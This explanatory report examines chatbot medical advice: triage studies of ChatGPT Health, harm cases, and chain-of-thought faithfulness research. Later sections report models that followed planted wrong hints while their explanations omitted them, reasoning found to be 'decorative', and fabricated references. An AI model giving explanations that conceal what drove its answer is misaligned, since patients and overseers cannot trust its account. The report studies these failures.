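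Ethan Goh, who leads a network on AI research and evaluation at Stanford, raised a different objection in the same article: people may question a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts and has good reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened, which the trial could not reproduce. It is therefore hard to say which way this biases the result.

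### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and the figure spread widely.

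The researchers used written clinical scenarios rather than real patients. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 resulting scenarios in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a statement that could sway the judgement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This gave 960 responses. Every prompt required a short explanation, a level of confidence and one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

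Three physicians set the correct answers using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They worked independently of one another and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three were also authors of the study. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The results for the other half, which had a single correct answer, were as follows:

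| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The emergency row covers only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In the asthma responses that the researchers quote, ChatGPT Health explained that the patient could still speak in full sentences and then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

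A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies tested, so the team added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses to those cases. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The 52% and 17% figures both depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general. The reviewer also pointed out, in comments that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper, that counting 960 responses overstates the size of the test when most of the variations barely change the answer.

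In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, adding a statement that could sway the judgement raised the share of responses that shifted to a different level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. A patient who writes "it's probably heartburn" is adding a similar statement. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Mentioning a barrier to care had no significant effect.

The stated confidence did not help in spotting errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for incorrect ones, and this small gap disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

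The team also checked whether the product displayed its crisis-line message when a patient described suicidal thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni described these alerts as inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. The published counts show that the alerts were inconsistent more than inverted. The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to the three highest-risk scenarios and in 25 of 128 responses (20%) to the other four. For one high-risk patient, it appeared every time when no laboratory results were given and never when they were included.

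### The dispute over the 52%

OpenAI objected to how the researchers posed the questions. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT don't typically unfold that way. Ramaswamy and colleagues had acknowledged that requiring a single-letter answer leaves out the hedged advice a model might otherwise give, but they argued that their tidy, complete vignettes probably made the task easier than real use.

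A group at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the format mattered. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variants, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region. With the original prompt, the six models were correct 81.8% of the time, close to the 80.0% that ChatGPT Health had scored on the same versions. On the four emergency vignettes, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

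| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 20.8% |

The 50% needs careful reading because the two language models that judged the free-text answers were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. They converted each answer into a letter, and every answer they marked as too low became a C. For the ketoacidosis patient with no test results, the typical reply was to check blood glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't test. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers attached conditions of this kind.

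Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard such replies as a reasonable first turn in a conversation that the test cuts short. A patient who takes the readings and acts on them will reach the hospital in time, but the advice leaves that decisive check to her, and the Oxford participants often missed the most important part of a model's reply. A patient who remembers only "get seen today" may wait for an appointment. The safety of these answers therefore depends on what people do with them, which neither triage study measured.

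The researchers collected new answers for each format in the replication, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. They also withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance, because the patient-style rewrites with free-text answers scored slightly worse overall than the original prompt.

Asthma remains the most consistent problem. When the vignette gave only symptoms, most answers in every format recommended less urgent care than the emergency room. The original study treated the emergency room as the only right choice, but the physician who audited a sample of the answers disagreed. Part of the 52% therefore reflects disagreement among doctors about how urgent this patient's condition is.

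### Documented harm

Vignette studies involve no treatment, so evidence of actual injury has to come from other sources. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes the best-known case, that of a 60-year-old man who was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he spent three months using sodium bromide, which he had bought online, in place of salt.

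*His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and paranoia, and doctors placed him in a psychiatric ward under an involuntary hold. The cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when people took bromide as a sedative. His blood tests fitted the diagnosis, but the doctors could not interpret them until they learned what he had been eating (Psychiatric Times, 2025).

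The poisoning is well documented, but BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify the man's exchange with ChatGPT. His exact question is therefore unknown, as is whether the reply recommended eating bromide or mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose, such as cleaning. The reply may have included a warning that he ignored. Asking ChatGPT a similar question afterwards can't show what he was told, because the answer depends on the wording and the model version. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by referring the publication to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

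Seven lawsuits filed in California in 2025 allege that ChatGPT contributed to several suicides and to psychological harm, according to Fortune (2026). No court has yet tested these claims, and they concern emotional conversations more than diagnostic suggestions.

Cases like these show that harm can happen, but not how often. The rate is the number of people harmed divided by the number who acted on similar advice, and both numbers are unknown. Doctors publish unusual cases, such as bromism, which hardly anyone gets now. If a man died at home of a heart attack after a chatbot suggested indigestion, his death would look like any other sudden death unless somebody found the chat and reported it. OpenAI's weekly count of people with health questions can't be the denominator, since it covers much more than requests for a diagnosis.

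A case report also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The man might have found the same idea on a website. Stories of chatbots that saved a life are also weak evidence, because people who received ordinary or useless advice don't make the news.

### Compared with what?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks critics of AI medical advice often choose the wrong comparison. He told NPR, in a story carried by its member station KIOS, that care is expensive and hard to get, and that advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Anil Dash, a technology writer and advocate, thought ChatGPT Health was a bad idea but made a similar point about access in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). He called it far more accessible than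 the care most people can afford and often fairly accurate, especially compared with WebMD or Reddit. The argument has become more pressing in the US since the Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies expired, leaving many people without coverage.

The Oxford trial tests part of this argument. Its control group looked for information as they ordinarily would. Compared with them, the chatbot users were no better at choosing where to seek care and worse at identifying the medical problem, so chatbots using 2024 models were no improvement on a web search. That result may not hold for current models or in other countries. British participants know and trust the National Health Service's website, and people elsewhere may find much worse pages.

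Every group in the trial received some help, so it did not test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Wachter's claim is plausible for someone who would otherwise ignore a dangerous symptom, as long as the chatbot tells her to get help. It is less plausible for someone who was already inclined to go to hospital but stays at home because of a calm reply. A fair test would need to include both kinds of people and recruit those who lack care.

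False alarms also do more harm to people with little access to care. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit in 65% of responses about patients who only needed to rest at home, and in 95% when the message contained no test results. An insured patient loses an afternoon to such a visit, but an uninsured patient may get a bill she can't pay, or learn to ignore the advice.

Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, told NPR that he discourages people from using chatbots to triage emergencies. He recommends them shortly before or after a doctor's visit, when patients can use what they have learned to ask better questions and a clinician can correct a wrong suggestion.

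## How a plausible explanation differs from a clinical judgement

A doctor who corrects a chatbot's suggestion usually relies on medical knowledge and on what she learned by questioning the patient and perhaps examining him. She has also considered what would happen if she were wrong. Her notes may record only a few lines of this. A language model produces text that resembles those notes, so a reader can easily assume that the model did the same work.

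### What a clinical judgement contains

In their review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues note that medical educators have no agreed definition of it. They adopt a working definition of it as combining and updating information from several sources over time to form, revise and justify a view of the patient's problem and to decide on tests and treatment. Much of this involves actions taken over hours or weeks, whereas a written rationale is a single piece of text.

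A plausible explanation can lack findings that a doctor would deliberately look for. In the invented case of the woman with chest tightness, a doctor would ask whether the tightness came on with effort, because the answer helps to separate angina from reflux, and would record the heart's electrical activity. The chatbot's explanation also mentioned exertion, but the model had made that detail up instead of asking. The two Claude models in *KlinikeBench* did ask most of the essential questions, but choosing tests may be harder. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which imitates an oral exam, models were generally better at selecting items for the clinical review than at ordering relevant investigations. The researchers suggest that the cases may already have contained so much information that further tests seemed unnecessary.

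A doctor also starts with a rough probability for each disease, based on the patient's age, history and where the patient seeks help. Chest pain is more likely to come from the heart in a 56-year-old with high blood pressure than in a teenager. The doctor then revises these probabilities as results arrive.

Deciding what to do takes more than accurate probabilities. On the woman's message alone, reflux may well have been the most likely cause, so the chatbot's ranking could have been defensible. The advice was still unsafe, because a missed heart problem can kill her, which makes it a much worse mistake than calling an ambulance unnecessarily. A doctor weighs those two mistakes against each other and plans for being wrong by telling the patient which changes to watch for, how long to wait and where to go if she gets worse. The chatbot told the woman to see a doctor this week if the feeling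 persisted, but didn't tell her what to do if she got worse in the night.

Finally, a doctor is accountable for a clinical judgement, whereas a chatbot asked to justify its explanation can only generate more text. If the doctor sends the woman home and she has a heart attack, her family, his colleagues or a court can ask him why, and he can lose his licence.

A model can write out several of these parts, such as a starting probability or a list of warning signs, while a busy doctor's note may contain neither. But a reader can't assume that the model has considered something its text leaves out.

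### A good fit to a rare disease

The starting probability is the easiest part to miss, because an explanation can be convincing without it. Bayes' rule shows how much it matters. In odds form, the rule is

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it.

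Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has attacks of headache, sweating and a pounding heart. The chatbot suggests a phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, and explains: "This tumour classically causes these three symptoms together because it releases surges of adrenaline." The explanation is medically sound and matches everything he reported.

The following numbers are invented. One in 10,000 patients who see a family doctor has the tumour. Of those who have it, 90% get all three symptoms, and 1% of the other patients also get them, for other reasons such as panic attacks.

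- Odds before: 1 / 9,999
- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 / 0.01 = 90
- Odds after: 90 / 9,999 ≈ 0.009, a probability of about 0.9%

Of a million such patients, 100 have the tumour, and 90 of those have the symptoms. Another 9,999 have the symptoms without the tumour, and the man is almost certainly one of them. The explanation described how well his symptoms fit the tumour (90% of people with the tumour have them), but left out how rare the tumour is and how many people have the same symptoms without it.

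Now suppose he has a blood test that is positive in 95% of people with the tumour and 5% of people without it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the test's error rates do not depend on his symptoms, a positive result raises the odds to about 0.17, or a probability of 15%. A negative result would lower the probability to about 1 in 2,100.

A doctor could reasonably order that test even though she thinks the tumour very unlikely. Testing is worthwhile when the odds of disease exceed the harm of an unnecessary test divided by the harm of a missed tumour. If missing the tumour is 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 0.005, and the man's odds of 0.009 are above it. An operation is much riskier. If missing the tumour is only five times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the threshold is 0.2. Even a positive blood test wouldn't raise his odds that far,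 so she would want a scan first. The same explanation can therefore be enough to justify a blood test but not an operation.

A language model can do this arithmetic. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model that Brodeur and colleagues tested matched or exceeded physicians at reasoning under uncertainty. But a fluent paragraph about symptoms looks equally complete to a reader whether or not the model took the disease's rarity into account.

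### How far a new finding should shift an opinion

Script concordance testing, which medical educators have used for decades, measures how well someone revises an opinion. Each question gives a short case, a working hypothesis and one new piece of information. The candidate rates how much the information makes the hypothesis more or less likely, typically on a scale from −2 to +2. If the hypothesis is angina, the fact that a woman's chest tightness began while she was climbing stairs should get a positive rating, and the fact that she is left-handed should get a zero.

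These questions often have no single right answer, so the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin explain in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008). Under the usual scoring rule, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose +1 and three choose +2, a candidate who answers +2 gets half credit.

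Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions from ten collections. Their 2025 study in *NEJM AI* compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. A summary, the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives these scores:

| Model | Trained to reason before answering | Score |
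|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The models that reason before answering matched or exceeded students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. Experts also lose points when they disagree with the panel, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean it was wrong a third of the time. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores on a different script concordance test of 76.7 for specialists, 71.2 for residents and 51.6 for students.

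The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose −2 or +2 too often and zero too rarely. McCoy explains in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that about 30% of the questions contained irrelevant information that should not have changed the diagnosis, and that the models treated it as significant 90% of the time. He worries that a model can justify its error so persuasively that the reader accepts it. Irrelevant information makes this easy, because a model can usually write a medically sensible sentence linking almost any detail to almost any disease.

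It is less clear whether training models to reason makes this worse. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) states that some recent improvements in AI reasoning increased the overconfidence. GPT-4o scored higher than three of the reasoning models in the table. But o3, another reasoning model, had the highest score, so the extra reasoning does not always hurt. All these models are now more than a year old, and their scores are weak evidence of how their successors handle irrelevant findings.

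### Altered questions and similar cases

A doctor sometimes has to conclude that none of the obvious diagnoses fits. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with the exam questions in which "None of the other answers" is the only right choice. They asked all six models in the study to write out a chain of thought, according to the PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*

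Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. These counts may include only the errors that the substitution added, but the models differed widely either way. The step-by-step text did not stop the weaker models from choosing a familiar wrong answer, and a patient who saw only that text would have read an argument for the wrong disease.

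Researchers can also change the details of a case so that the correct diagnosis changes. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) used 217 pairs of related cases in maternal and child health. Its model, adapted from Google's open Gemma 4, diagnosed both cases in a pair correctly 53.5% of the time when it answered directly. This rose to 63.6% when the model wrote out its reasoning first and the researchers prompted it to finish any incomplete answers. A model that got 73% of single cases right, with independent errors, would also get both cases right about 53% of the time (0.73²), so these scores alone don't show a special weakness in telling similar cases apart.

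Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, asked whether models explain similar cases in similar ways. Education researchers believe that experienced doctors reuse a mental template for each kind of problem, so a cardiologist looks for much the same distinguishing findings in every patient with chest pain. Patel collected 750 explanations by running five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 difficult journal cases with three different prompts. Patel asked only for a differential with probabilities in the first prompt, told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis in the second, and required it to defend or update each diagnosis in turn in the third.

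GPT-5.4 then converted each explanation into a graph, a network whose points are symptoms, diagnoses and other clinical details, and whose links show relations such as "supports" or "argues against". Patel, who is a physician, checked 30 graphs and found 98.4% of the links correct. He sorted the cases into 20 clinical groups and scored how alike the graphs were:

| Graphs compared | Similarity (0 to 1) |
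|---|---|
| Same explanation, converted twice by the same model | 0.825 |
| Same explanation, converted by two different models | 0.593 |
| Clinically similar cases | 0.475 |
| Clinically dissimilar cases | 0.472 |
| Graphs with randomly shuffled labels | 0.466 |

Explanations of similar cases were hardly more alike than explanations of unrelated ones. When prompted to defend or update each diagnosis, models gave more analysis of the findings that separate one disease from another, but their explanations were no more consistent between cases. Two models' explanations were also about as similar when both had the right diagnosis (0.488) as when both had the wrong one (0.484). A patient who gets similarly structured arguments from two chatbots should not take the resemblance as evidence that they are right.

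The overall similarity score is a poor test of medical content. About 89% of its value comes from two measures of the graph's form, which are high for almost any pair, and only about 0.3% comes from shared symptoms and diagnoses. Patel therefore repeated the comparison using content alone. Similar cases then scored higher than dissimilar ones (0.0021 against 0.0006), but both scores are close to zero. Even converting the same explanation twice gave a content score of only 0.43, so the method misses much of the overlap. Patel also had no doctors' explanations for comparison. His results are best read as a failure to find consistent reasoning, not as evidence that the models reason inconsistently.

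### What confidence and citations add

Explanations often come with signs of reliability, such as a percentage or a list of references. These make an answer more plausible, but they help the reader only if they are accurate.

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful for planning, but it doesn't necessarily help a patient judge a particular answer. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same whether an answer is correct or not. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's confidence hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers.

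Changes in confidence may be more informative. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models whose confidence rose or fell more as they gathered information tended to improve more in accuracy. The DeepSeek and Llama models in that study raised their confidence mainly when moving towards the correct diagnosis. This is a correlation across simulated cases, and a chatbot user who sees only a final percentage can't observe these changes. The models in the script concordance tests also made large shifts in response to irrelevant facts, which is another reason not to rely on such changes.

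The 2026 *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots shows that a confident tone can accompany poor content. Researchers put questions in five health categories to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. They judged about half of the responses problematic and almost 20% highly problematic, The Spokesman-Review reports. The chatbots often answered with certainty, and the only two refusals came from Meta AI. They did better on closed questions than on open ones, and better on vaccines and cancer than on stem cells and nutrition.

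The audit covered general health information, so the 50% figure is not a rate of misdiagnosis. The figure also depends on the choice of topics, and would probably have been lower with more questions about vaccines and fewer about stem cells.

The choice of topics does less to explain why no chatbot ever gave a complete and accurate reference list. A list can fail that standard because of one wrong date, which matters much less than an invented article. Early versions of ChatGPT often invented articles. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, from 2023, 47% of the references were fabricated and 93% had an error. The paper cites error rates between 4% and 48% in peer-reviewed articles. Chatbots that search the web can now link to real pages, but those pages may not support the sentences that cite them. Readers learn almost nothing about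 an answer by counting its references, and have to open each source to check whether it supports the claim.

### Doctors' explanations are incomplete too

A defender of these tools can reply that doctors don't explain themselves perfectly either. An experienced physician may recognise a disease within seconds and work out the reasons when she writes her note. The note may leave out diagnoses she considered and dismissed, or a hunch she can't easily put into words.

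Written reasoning is also difficult to assess. Jiang and colleagues describe IDEA, a tool for scoring the reasoning in clinical notes. Agreement among raters was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.84 with a revised version. These figures don't measure how often doctors compose their reasons after reaching a judgement. Such tools also generally depend on written reasoning being a meaningful account of what the writer thought. Jiang and colleagues doubt that this holds for doctors, and doubt it much more for language models.

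Doctors' notes are also incomplete, so it would be unreasonable to reject a model's explanation for incompleteness alone. A colleague can still check an explanation against the patient's record, even if it was written after the decision.

A doctor's note is only part of the evidence for her judgement. The chart shows which tests she ordered and when she changed the treatment, and a nurse may have watched her examine the patient. She may have asked about exertion without writing it in her note, whereas a chatbot's conversation contains every question put to the patient. Doctors' flaws can't justify a chatbot's invented references, or confidence figures that are nearly the same for right and wrong answers, because a patient may rely on either when deciding whether to seek care.

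A colleague who doubts a doctor's note can ask the doctor what she found when she pressed on the patient's abdomen. The doctor may misremember or defend herself, but she is describing an examination that happened. A chatbot that has only the patient's message has made no such observation. Readers would also need separate evidence to know whether its original explanation played any part in producing the diagnosis.

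## Whether the displayed reasoning produced the diagnosis

To find out whether a written explanation played any part in producing a diagnosis, researchers change something and run the model again.

In an edit test, researchers alter the reasoning or the question and check whether the model's answer and explanation change. The chatbot in the invented case wrote that reflux was likely because the woman's chest tightness did not start with exertion. A researcher could change that sentence to say that the tightness did start with exertion, then have the model continue from the altered explanation. If the model still recommends an antacid, its answer probably did not depend on that sentence. The researcher could also add the stairs to the woman's message and check whether the new explanation mentions them.

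In a hint test, researchers add a cue that provides no medical evidence, such as a statement that the answer is B, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. The woman's "so it's probably that" worked as this kind of hint.

Both methods date from 2023 and were first used on general questions, not medical ones. Turpin and colleagues showed that when the order of the options determined a model's answer, the model gave made-up reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues cut short or altered chains of thought to see whether the answers changed.

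### An audit of 14 models

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large set of edit tests on medical questions. The tests used 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four public collections: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Eleven of the 14 models were small open ones, which anyone can download and run, and two of those were trained to reason at length. The other three were commercial: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

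The researchers used 30 kinds of edit and collected about 364,000 responses. Seventeen of the edits changed the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step or swapping two steps. The other 13 changed the question by removing a sentence, adding an irrelevant fact, altering the patient's age or sex, turning "reports" into "does not report", reversing the severity of a condition or shifting the timing of symptoms.

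The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama explained that acetazolamide prevents altitude sickness and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Acute mountain sickness comes on within hours or days of a climb, whereas the chronic disease develops in people who have lived at high altitude for years. Llama again described the acute illness and chose acetazolamide, so its explanation still addressed the original question.

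The unchanged answer would not have revealed this, because doctors also use acetazolamide for the chronic disease and it is still the best of the four options. A model that had read the new word carefully could also have chosen acetazolamide.

Keeping the original answer was defensible for most of the edits. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. "Defensible" is more accurate than "correct" because the clinicians could also call a case ambiguous, and they agreed that the original answer definitely stood in only 60.4% of cases. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit only added an irrelevant fact, which would not be expected to change the answer. Even when an unchanged answer is defensible, it doesn't show whether the model took the edit into account.

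Xu and colleagues therefore checked the text as well as the answer. They used only the edits to age, sex, negation and severity, which gave 10,615 cases:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Text does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate, is the share of these edits to which neither the text nor the answer responds. It was 72.9%. Llama's answer on mountain sickness belongs in this group. If Llama had written that the question was about the chronic disease but that acetazolamide was still the best option, the case would have counted among the 7.6%.

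The rate covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers had saved only the answer letters for the commercial ones, not the reasoning. It was between 68% and 96% for nine of the 11. The other two, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (51%) and Meditron (26%), were not more faithful. Their rates were lower largely because their answers often changed although the text did not mention the edit. The two clinicians assessed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful.

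The researchers decided whether a text mentioned an edit by searching for the new word. One of them checked a sample by hand and found that this method counted too many mentions. A language model that judged by meaning instead gave almost the same overall rate, 74.3%, so the count of unmentioned edits seems sound.

The count is harder to interpret, because an explanation can leave out a detail that doesn't matter. Judging by how often each edit could be applied, more than half of the 10,615 cases changed only the patient's age or sex. If the question asks which nerve a broken arm has damaged, a good explanation has no reason to mention that the patient is now a woman. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect when a model processed the new detail, treated it as irrelevant and left it out of the explanation. Some edits also produced strange questions, because the rule for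 age turned middle-aged adults into children or people of 75 and over. One clinician judged 6% of the edited questions invalid, and the other judged 27% invalid.

### What damaged reasoning did to the answers

The researchers ran two further tests that don't depend on what the text mentions. In one, they gave each model a partly damaged copy of its own chain of thought and asked it to continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of them.

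However, accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. Cutting Mistral 7B's reasoning short changed 30% of its answers but raised its average accuracy by 1.7 points, because some wrong answers became right. The damage was also mild, and none of the edits inserted a false medical claim. One slightly shifted a randomly chosen number. Another added a remark, such as a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic, that a model could sensibly ignore while reasoning about pneumonia.

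In the other test, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning. They did about as well as they had with it. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 points higher without its reasoning. These models evidently did not need a chain of thought for these questions, but when they did write one, they might still have used it to reach their answers.

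The test questions come from public collections that the models may have seen in training, and many ask for a fact that a model either remembers or doesn't. Written reasoning adds little to such answers. A patient's muddled account of several symptoms may require more reasoning, so the results could be different for those cases.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning they tested "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the final answer. In their terms, reasoning is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a reader check a diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether it misleads anyone.

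### Four experiments on commercial models

Afolabi and colleagues tested larger models that the public uses: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first three of their four experiments used the same 100 questions from MedQA.

In the first, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

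The researchers removed the evidence that a step cited, and the model then wrote new reasoning from what was left, although they describe this as removing the step itself. One question describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of trapped microbes. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" would not change a paediatrician's diagnosis, because the next sentence says he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

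In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removing the cited evidence lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points across the three models, so it did some harm overall. They concluded instead that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the evidence was not supporting the answers as it was supposed to. But their calculation compares percentages of groups that differ greatly in size. For GPT-5, removals corrected 31% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled 5% of those that had been right. The model had originally got 8 questions wrong and 92 right, so it gained about 2.5 correct answers and lost 4.6.

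The second experiment tested whether the models would pick up a pattern in the position of the right answer. The researchers showed them three worked examples in which the answer was always B, followed by a question whose answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but this was not an omission, since the pattern hardly influenced their answers. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023 were much easier to mislead this way, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

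Newer models may be more robust, although the order of the answer options still mattered in the audit by Xu and colleagues. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39% when they shuffled the options. A fall that steep would make the model's exam scores almost meaningless, so it would be worth ruling out a scoring error before relying on this result.

### Wrong hints

In the third experiment, which produced the clearest result, the researchers added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. This line was sometimes true and sometimes false. They asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and then an answer.

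| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 20% | 26% | 13% |
| Chose the wrongly hinted answer | 80% | 74% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation mentioned a correct hint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models could answer most of these questions correctly, so the hint must have caused most of the errors. GPT-5 and Gemini still gave medical arguments for the hinted option as though they had reached it unaided. Claude mentioned wrong hints about half the time, which would have given a reader some warning, but it followed about 80% of them whether it mentioned them or not.

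The software that counted these mentions searched for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed an explanation that referred to "the answer you gave". Afolabi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found no errors, but they treat their figures as minimums. The differences in how often the models followed a hint are uncertain because the test had only 100 questions. GPT-5's 74%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 82%. The gap between 51% and zero is too large to be due to chance.

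The hint was also unusually blunt. Whoever set the question stated it as fact, so a model might reasonably have treated it as reliable. A patient who writes that it's probably heartburn is offering an opinion, and statements of that kind changed far fewer answers in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health. The 74% to 85% range is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot adopts a patient's guess, but it shows that an explanation can omit the main cause of an answer.

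In the fourth experiment, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each reply to 30 posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5. The physicians saw clear differences in medical accuracy, giving average ratings of 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay people found the three about equally trustworthy, with averages of 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. Lay people's trust in GPT-5's replies was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.03), while for Gemini the correlation was moderate (0.47).

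These ratings measure the quality and plausibility of the replies. Even a physician can't tell by reading a reply what caused the model to write it, so the fourth experiment provides no direct evidence about faithfulness.

### Reasoning that helps without any one step mattering

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) add a case between reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that has no effect on it. They tested 16 models on six tasks, including MedQA, and removed sentences from the chain of thought.

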